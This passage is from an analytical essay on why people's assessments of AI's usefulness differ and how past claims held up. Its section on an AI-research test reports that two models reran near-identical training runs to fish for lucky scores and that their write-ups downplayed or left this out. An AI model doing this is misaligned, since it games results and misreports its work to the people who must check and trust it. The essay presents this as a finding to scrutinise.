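The same calculation can be done with figures from real jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test OpenAI built from professionals' work, considered an expert who tries the model, reviews the result and does the job herself if it isn't good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reworks the figures for GPT-5, now an old model. The average task took 404 minutes by hand, reviewing the AI's version took 109, and 39% of the versions were good enough, so an expert who tried once would work about 1.12 times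 as fast. By the formula above, an expert who took 50% longer to review the AI's version would have lost time.

Some users barely check the AI's work. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst will honestly report the bigger saving, at least until somebody finds the errors.

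### Uneven ability

An AI's chance of success also varies from task to task, and users can't tell in advance where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier".

In an experiment with management consultants, first published in 2023, those who used AI worked 25% faster on tasks that suited it. The researchers also set a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they had chosen because the model handled it badly. AI users were again faster on this task, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Both groups of AI users could truthfully say that it had sped them up, though only the first would have been wise to keep using it for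 that kind of work.

More recent models are uneven too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) gave people and AI models 85 picture puzzles, such as counting regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although Fable 5 scored highest of any model on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Models released since the test may do better.

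People tend to expect an AI's abilities to be more even than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's skill at one task to predict its skill at others, even after seeing evidence that it didn't. This can lead to the misplaced trust that Morris warns about, or to unwarranted distrust, as when someone watches a chatbot miscount loops and decides that it can't do accounts.

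Epoch's tests on its own staff's work show how this could lead colleagues in one office to disagree. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee and no help. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that needed judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a graphic that Fable 5.1 designed after receiving many examples of Epoch's style. It was cluttered, whereas a human designer's version was clean and simple. Epoch's programmers and designers could easily form different opinions of the same model. Newer models may divide people in the same way, since those Hong tested in November also fell short of Epoch's standard.

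People may find it harder to agree about the faults that remain, such as a joyless website, than about an invoice that adds up wrongly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the website it built, but the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable needed only minutes to fix each problem once he had pointed it out. He admits that he sometimes can't tell whether such a result shows a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

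### Different models under the same name

People who say they have "tried AI" may have used very different products. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described two groups talking past each other. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, one group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and laughed at the mistakes, while the other was paying for the strongest models and using them for programming, mathematics and research.

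Karpathy thought both groups were accurately describing what they saw. The voice mode fumbled very easy questions, while OpenAI's best paid coding tool could work for an hour and reorganise an entire program. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) added that many people didn't realise the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When he asked the voice mode how recent its knowledge was, the answer was April 2024. A model's answers about itself can be wrong, but a two-year-old model would explain the fumbling.

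Karpathy gave two reasons for AI's rapid progress in programming. Software can test automatically whether a program works, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of clear passes and failures, which they can't do with essays. Businesses also pay well for programming tools, so AI companies put most of their effort there. If he is right, a novelist and a programmer will have different experiences even on the most expensive subscription.

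Karpathy's observation did not come from a survey, but tests do show big differences between models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) covers a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others each completed fewer than 20%. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores roughly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Two people who both say they use Claude may therefore have very different chances of success.

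The best model also depends on the job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Some people can't get the strongest versions at any price. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but restricts a version without the same safeguards to vetted groups.

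The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that better models would win over casual users. In a passage that Willison quotes, Evans says at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay. OpenAI blames a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, but Evans suspects the company is avoiding a simpler explanation, that it hasn't yet built something most people need. A cleverer chatbot may not be much help to someone who can't think of anything to ask one on an average day.

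Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is no better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most household purposes but does better on long or difficult jobs. This suggests that differences between models explain disagreements about professional work better than disagreements about recipes. However, Opus 5.5 is itself a strong model, so the comparison shows little about the free ones.

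### Reports that go out of date

An accurate report about AI can become misleading within months. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compares the two models on 26 difficult programming tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 53% of its first attempts, while Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks later, succeeded on 71%. The exact gain is uncertain because the test is small and Sobel's employer, Snorkel AI, sells data to AI developers.

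An improvement of that size would change Ben's verdict. At 53% his reports would take about 63 minutes on average, three more than by hand. At 71% they would take about 52, so he would save eight minutes even if he were no better at using the chatbot. Progress on other tasks has been even faster. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

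Bad reports about AI probably go out of date more often than good ones. Suppose Ann uses a chatbot every week and Ben has stopped using it. Ann will notice when it improves, but a year later Ben may still be telling people, accurately, about the mistakes he saw. Reports like his would make AI look worse than it is, even if nobody were campaigning against it.

But new models aren't better in every way. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many respects, and he continued to use Opus 5.5 for most of his work. So a satisfied user can become a critic after an update.

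### Skill

Users also get different results from the same model because they give it different instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 ordinary instructions, more than half of the PDF documents it produced contained stray black squares. They then wrote general instructions telling it to check its work and look at an image of each page before finishing. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Someone who didn't know to ask for these checks could reasonably have called GPT-5's documents unprofessional.

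With the better instructions, the share of GPT-5's work that experts preferred rose by only five percentage points. For Ann and Ben, five points would be worth three minutes a report. Skill in checking may matter more, since the whole difference between them comes from the 20 extra minutes Ben needs to check. Experts can often see at a glance what a beginner would have to look up.

Knowing when not to use AI is another skill, and people seem to lack it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 Americans to predict how long 24 short tasks would take with and without AI, and timed 836 others doing them. The tasks included naming Olympic medallists and editing a text. People predicted that AI would save 68.5 seconds a task. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. Frequent AI users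 were no better at predicting the time than other people.

The study used GPT-4o, an old model, but a newer one might not have changed the results much for easy tasks. GPT-4o answered in about three seconds, so participants spent nearly all their time writing the question and dealing with the reply.

### Moral objections

Someone who thinks AI companies steal from artists, or who fears for her job, may also judge what AI produces more harshly. Morris gives several reasons why people resist self-driving cars: they worry that the cars will take drivers' jobs, misunderstand the cars' safety record, and hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers. The worry about jobs would apply even if the cars drove perfectly, but someone who has it may more readily believe bad news about crashes, and may call a car that is safer than most drivers "not good enough".

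Admirers of AI may be biased in the other direction. They may forgive a chatbot for mistakes they would never accept from a colleague.

Moral bias is harder to demonstrate than the other causes. People who refuse to use AI on principle also have less experience of it, so their low opinion of its quality may come from old reports instead of their principles. An AI label also doesn't always count against a piece of work. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. A good test would give people identical pieces of work, tell a random half that AI had made them, and ask separately about the quality of the work and the morality of using AI. If only the people who object to AI rated the labelled work lower, their objections would be affecting their judgment of its quality.

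### Telling real differences from distorted ones

If people disagree because AI helps some of them more than others, their opinions should match their measured results. If Ben and Ann swapped tasks, he should become more positive about AI and she should become less enthusiastic. If hype and hostile posts cause the disagreement, people with the same results should still disagree, and their opinions should reflect what they have read.

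To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people real jobs and randomly choose which ones they do with AI. They would time the work, and experts who didn't know which jobs had involved AI would check it for errors, much as Lijo recommends. The researchers would also ask participants how much they thought AI had helped, and record which adverts, news and posts about AI they had seen. It would be better still to show more of this material to a randomly chosen group, because enthusiasts may seek out good news about AI.

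Even careful timing can't show whether AI helped with a particular job, because nobody knows how long that job would have taken without it. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by the research group METR, in which programmers fixed 246 software problems, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The results are consistent with AI having helped with only 3% of the problems, but also with 82%. One of those programmers could believe that AI nearly always helps and another that it hardly ever does, and the data would not rule out either view.

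In Yu's experiment, AI saved time on harder tasks but not on easy ones, so people who do different work would be right to disagree about whether it helps. But participants expected too much from it on both kinds of task. They also found the work less tiring with AI, which may be why some people honestly say it saves them time when it doesn't.

Adverts and online posts could make two honest users, Ann and Ben, disagree more than their results justify. Ann saves 15 minutes a report by using AI, but after a month of enthusiastic adverts she thinks she saves 30. Ben loses five minutes a report, but after a month of angry posts he thinks he loses 20. They believe their results are 50 minutes apart, when the real gap is 20. Without the adverts and posts, they would argue less but still disagree.

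## When claims about AI were checked, were they too high or too low?

Ann, who thinks her chatbot saves 30 minutes a report when it saves 15, could discover her mistake by timing her work. Researchers and journalists have done similar checks on several famous claims about AI and found some too high and others too low.

Famous cases can't show how often claims about AI are wrong, because a claim that fails a check is more likely to become famous than one that passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a wrong claim is 20 times as likely as a correct one to make the news. About half of the claims in the news would then be wrong, compared with 5% of all claims. Famous cases are better evidence of how people make these mistakes.

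### Did AI speed programmers up?

In early 2025 the research group METR ran the experiment that Lijo later reanalysed. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. Each chose jobs from their own to-do list, splitting big ones into pieces they could finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that job.

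METR (2026) reports that jobs took programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. On average, the programmers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

The programmers in METR's first experiment were experts working on code they knew well, with the tools available between February and June 2025. To see whether newer tools did better, METR started a second experiment that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Chance could explain either result, since the range for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the range for the new ones from 15% less to 9% more.

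METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

If a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would halve the time on four and make no difference to the other six, it would save her 20% overall. But if she leaves those four out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the experiment will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

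People soon posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected this mistake. The posts had used the more favourable of METR's two figures, which came from at most ten people, and left out METR's warning. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates the overall speed-up at 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot and 25% for the programmer who seems to have gained most.

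People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. Typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but her project may not have needed the chart.

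The survey gives several reasons to doubt the gains people reported. Looking back, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's first experiment, which involved different people, was measuring a slowdown at that time. METR's own staff, who know about that experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

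The programmers in the first experiment clearly misjudged their own speed, but it would be a mistake to quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Can AI do original mathematics?

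The claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems set by Paul Erdős grew in stages. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, it began with a modest post about GPT-5 dealing with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". When Kevin Weil of OpenAI passed on the news, he described them as "previously unsolved".

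Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck also announced the result, in a post that Marcus says 100,000 people viewed. The Decoder points out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working them out or looking them up.

Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, corrected the claim within hours, calling it "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

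The accurate version appeared a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), where Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney list ten problems whose published solutions GPT-5 had located, and ten more on which it had found partial results. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site marked 685 of 1,105 problems as open. Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across many papers, so mathematicians had wasted effort on questions that were already answered. By exaggerating GPT-5's capability, OpenAI's staff drew attention away from its ability to find existing solutions, which mathematicians needed.

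Many people drew the opposite lesson, that AI could only repeat what others had done. This view already had some support among researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast much faster progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

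AI exceeded these predictions in 2026, starting with a small result. In January a system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 on its own, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), and a volunteer skilled at finding forgotten solutions could find no earlier one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes such early successes as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728 was minor and could be solved with known methods, and another problem that AI had solved turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese competition.

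In May an internal OpenAI model answered a question that mathematicians did care about: how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only barely faster than n. The model used ideas from a distant branch of number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured was possible, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, was impressed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this result and two others "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

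In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

Some sceptics were slow to notice the result on unit distances. In June 2026, several weeks after it, the management writers Hamel and Zanini (2026) repeated in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that current systems cannot produce new knowledge.

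These results do not show how often AI succeeds when someone gives it an open problem. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that people announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom responded by choosing 68 difficult and interesting Erdős problems in advance and giving five models $300 of computing for each, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the others solved none. The test may underrate the models, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The test also allowed far less computing than companies can spend. Models released since September may do better.

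According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Liu, the company released 722 manuscripts in October from about 4,000 attempted problems, so most attempts apparently failed. Within days it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. Liu and his collaborators ran their checking software on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in each.

The October 2025 mistake is still easy to make. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a 2026 run in which AI produced 126 apparently complete solutions to questions in one branch of analysis. The AI also came across 140 questions that someone had already answered in print, and the paper warns that some of the 126 solutions may not be new either.

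### New materials and new research methods

In 2023 Google DeepMind said that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new material structures, the equivalent of "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". According to Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* (2026), experts examined the work a few months later, found many of the structures very similar to known materials, and dismissed the discoveries as "hallucinations".

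That word may be too harsh, since the article doesn't report how many structures the experts examined. But the figure of 800 years counted predictions as finished discoveries. A computer's prediction that certain atoms could form a stable crystal is only a lead. Chemists still have to make the material, show that it differs from known materials, and find a use for it. Even if GNoME generated leads faster than any earlier method, that would not put it 800 years ahead in useful materials.

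The companies now say they are building AI that can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of Epoch AI's test of how close they are. The human benchmark was SDPO, a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access.

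By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch did not want to count improvements that broke the rules of the task. Correcting for both reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the experiments stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, one of which would probably score well by luck. Meta had done something similar when it tried 27 versions of Llama on a ranking site. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model with lucky scores. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating or confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything, which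 uses up part of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of SDPO without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test covers only one invention, so it doesn't show whether AI could rediscover an easier one.

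### The 95% report

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were having little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure came from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the Project NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Technology shares fell sharply that week, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, links the fall to the report.

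Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, noticed that the 95% figure appears in one sentence of the report with no explanation of how the researchers calculated it, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). The sample is also unclear. Fortune described 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public projects, whereas LeadDev quotes the report as citing 52 interviews and "hundreds of data points".

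The definition of success was also strict. The Marketing AI Institute, a training company, quotes it as requiring use "beyond pilot phase" with measurable targets, plus a financial return that the researchers assessed at six months. A tool that saved everyone an hour a week but produced no financial return by then would have counted as a failure.

The bigger problem Wiblin found was that about 80% of the companies had never tried a custom AI tool. About a quarter of those that had tried one succeeded, or about 5 in every 100 companies overall.

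| What happened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Never ran a trial | 80 |
| Ran a trial that didn't meet the definition of success | 15 |
| Ran a trial that did | 5 |

In the sample, 95% of companies had no success to report, mostly because they hadn't tried. Among those that had tried, about 75% failed. Some retellings wrongly applied the 95% figure to trials instead of companies. In February 2026, UnHerd still reported that 95% of pilot projects had seen no positive return.

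Wiblin adds that the researchers were all developing or selling the kind of AI the report recommends as the solution. A high failure rate for ordinary tools would help promote a new one, so a negative claim about AI can also be hype.

Wiblin goes too far when he calls the 95% figure "100% wrong" and says that the data point roughly the other way. Three trials in four did not succeed within six months, and if the percentages come from the 52 interviews, they describe about ten companies with trials and two or three successes. He also writes that over 90% of staff at the companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. A second article in Fortune (2025) reports the weaker finding that workers at over 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their work, while 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% finding would be true even if only one person at each of those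 companies used a chatbot this way.

Still, those personal accounts matter. An employee who finishes a report early with her own chatbot benefits, but if she spends the saved time on a longer lunch, the gain won't appear in her employer's financial results.

Better surveys also suggest that most companies had gained little. Hamel and Zanini cite a 2025 survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of whom said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity over the previous three years. They also cite a UBS survey from early 2025, in which 84% of firms expected to be using AI "in production at scale" within a year. In March 2026, only 19% of firms were. The 95% figure was wrong, but the claim that most companies had little to show for AI in 2025 was probably right.

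### Matt Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an investor who used to run an AI start-up, published an essay arguing that AI threatened any job done at a computer. His main evidence was his own experience. He wrote that when he described an app, the AI would produce tens of thousands of lines of code, test the result and make choices that required taste and judgment.

The essay went viral after software companies' shares had plunged earlier that month, when Anthropic released versions of its AI helper for lawyers, financial analysts and other professions. Eadicicco collected objections to the essay in a CNN article, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. Some experts doubted that even paid AI could do what Shumer described, and complained that he was vague about which model he had used and what app he had built. Shumer told CNN that he mostly used GPT-5.3 Codex,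 OpenAI's programming tool, and had built an app of "medium to high complexity" as a test. Eadicicco also noted that researchers had accused him in 2024 of exaggerating how well his own AI model worked, and that he had apologised.

James Landay, who co-founded an AI institute at Stanford, made a better argument. Like Karpathy, he pointed out that a machine can test its own code, but added that many jobs offer no such test. Shumer's apology was a reason to check these examples, but it couldn't show that they were false.

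Some of his critics' evidence was weak too. Eadicicco cited METR's 19% slowdown against the essay, though she noted that it came from early 2025 tools. METR published its doubts about the follow-up in the same month. UnHerd relied on the 95% figure and quoted the researcher François Chollet, who called the excitement "mass psychosis".

The programming half of Shumer's case has proved fairly accurate. METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. That length rose from a minute or two in late 2022 to 16 hours by May 2026, according to Hamel and Zanini. They object that the programmers METR hired were slow, since its own staff later did the same tasks five to 18 times faster. They also object that a worker who failed half the time would lose her job.

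Shumer's claim about every other job done on a computer has much less evidence behind it. Hamel and Zanini report METR's finding that the equivalent task length outside programming is 40 to 100 times shorter, which would make it roughly 10 to 24 minutes. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs so far as small and mixed. Shumer was making a prediction, so small effects after a few months don't refute him, but the skill he had seen AI show in one line of work was poor evidence about the rest.

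### Scoring eighteen months of forecasts

A forecast that gives a number and a date is easier to judge than an essay. Todd (2026) scored many such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some came from a panel that asked the same questions of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

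| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
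| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on economic output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found far-fetched, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

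Todd thinks his early mistake was to expect the fast progress of 2024 to slow down. He also misread test scores. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny. In that case, forecasters who add two points a year will fall further and further behind.

His scoring deserves some scepticism. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result supports his own view, although he reports his misses frankly. He also counts OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as solving a Millennium Prize problem. Liu objects that the proof concerned an easier version, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. This objection hardly affects the 2054 estimate, since the Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium problem.

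Another set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple tasks using a computer, and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their prediction was 20 points too low. These forecasts also tended to be too low, but by much less than the ones Todd describes. Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting two, and the people who answer such surveys may follow AI more closely than most.

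Most of these forecasts concern capability. Revenue is a better guide to usefulness, because customers don't usually pay for something they expect to be worthless. But revenue is also what buyers spend on AI. Hamel and Zanini report that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. That spending helped push AI revenue above the superforecasters' forecast, whether or not Uber got its money's worth.

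### Spending on AI and what it has returned

Investors are betting that AI will become more useful. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that building American data centres will take about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than the railway, electricity or motorway booms took. Five big technology companies invested about $97 billion in 2020, and he expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. This would be the first time their investment exceeded the cash their businesses bring in.

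The return so far is small. Furman put the boom's effect on American output at 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the rise in share prices. If the spending keeps growing by half a percent of output each year, he expects the 0.3% to reach about 0.7% by the end of 2028. If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, which he doesn't think would cause a recession.

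None of this counts what people gain by using the data centres, and Furman sees only faint signs of that so far.

Long-range estimates of that gain differ by about a factor of ten. Goldman Sachs projected that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. In a 2024 calculation that Hamel and Zanini summarise, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.53% to 0.66% over a decade. He assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of the tasks AI can affect and would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks.

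Acemoglu's estimate is much closer to what has happened so far, but its inputs describe the AI of 2024 or earlier. If newer models can profitably do more tasks, or save more on each one, his result will be too low. Early results may also understate later gains. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains did appear about ten years later, but they were short-lived and mostly in a few industries such as retailing. Nobody can say yet whether $10 trillion is too much to spend.

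### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

The famous cases only partly fit the idea that people underrate AI's abilities and overrate its usefulness.

| | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The Erdős announcement, GNoME, the AI agents' research write-ups | Forecasts of test scores, and the belief that original mathematics was decades away |
| Usefulness | Programmers' estimates of time saved, and firms' plans to use AI at scale | The 95% report |

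Claims about capability were too high when someone announced what a system had just done, and too low when someone predicted what systems would be able to do in a year or two. This is probably because announcers have a product to promote and can choose the best result, while forecasters have to imagine progress that hasn't happened. A false claim can also become true within months. AI had not solved an open Erdős problem on its own in October 2025, but it had by January 2026.

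Claims about usefulness tend more clearly to be too high. Another example is the AI tutor Khanmigo, which Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, said would "revolutionise education". Open Forum reports that students hardly used it, and Khan himself later said that for many of them "it was a non-event". Even if the tutor explained things well, it couldn't help students who didn't use it.

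The 95% report is the only usefulness claim that was too low, mainly because writers misdescribed what the number counted. Its broader message, that companies weren't getting much out of AI in 2025, agrees with the executives' survey. So there is little evidence that people underrate AI's usefulness. Such evidence may also be harder to find, because small time savings rarely get publicity and METR's second experiment lost the people who expected to gain most.

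One kind of error can lead to the other. Someone who sees little sign of AI in the productivity figures may decide that the models are weak, and someone who reads about the Riemann hypothesis may decide that AI is ready to run an office.

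## What makes claims about AI easier to trust or to check?

Thomas Bloom could correct OpenAI's Erdős announcement within hours because he runs the website that lists the problems. Most claims about AI have no such expert checking them. A small-firm owner who sees an advert for a customer-support chatbot relies on regulators to punish lies, platforms to expose fake praise and testers to publish results, and she has to question the claims herself when they fail to do so.

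### Laws against false claims and fake reviews

American law bans deceptive advertising whether or not it mentions AI, and the FTC can sue companies that break the law. It recently sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that the company said could replace customer service staff. The FTC alleged that Air AI told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that some lost as much as $250,000. Air AI also promised refunds that it rarely paid.

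The marketing had started by February 2023, but the FTC did not sue until August 2025. A settlement in March 2026 imposed a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the operators could not pay. They owe $50,000, a fifth of what the worst-hit customers allegedly lost. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities, which may protect more people than the money will.

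FTC enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, because customers could use its software to produce fake reviews. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the agency has since cancelled its order against the company, saying that it brought consumers no benefit and burdened AI innovation. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The agency's earlier work on AI had mostly dealt with false claims about what products can do (Inside Privacy, 2026).

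In August 2024, the FTC issued a rule that bans buying or selling fake reviews, followers and likes (FTC, 2024). It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and running a supposedly independent review site for one's own products. The FTC says that advertising and public relations firms can be liable, as well as the companies that hire them.

According to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*, a buyer of fake likes breaks the rule only if they knew or should have known that the likes were fake. The rule also covers only commercial uses, so a political group that bought likes for its posts about AI would probably not break it.

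The FTC has begun to enforce the rule, though not yet in a prominent case about AI. It accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews written by the company's own staff. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, TruHeight also used bots posing as customers to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Inside Privacy reports that in May 2026 the government sued a home-repair business and asked for civil penalties under the rule. AI companies could use the same methods as TruHeight, so these cases may deter some of them.

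### Paid posts

Influencers who hide that they were paid to praise a product can be guilty of deception under the FTC Act, an older law that generally bans unfair and deceptive business practices, according to the National Law Review. But someone has to find the payment and bring a case. Kelley Drye's *All Bets are Off as Polymarket Faces Lawsuit Over Influencer Campaigns* describes a private lawsuit alleging that a marketing chief at Polymarket, a site for betting on news events, sent influencers at least $350,000 from a personal PayPal account. Influencers allegedly also filmed fake winning bets. Grigera Naón (2026) judged that federal regulators were unlikely to do much about it.

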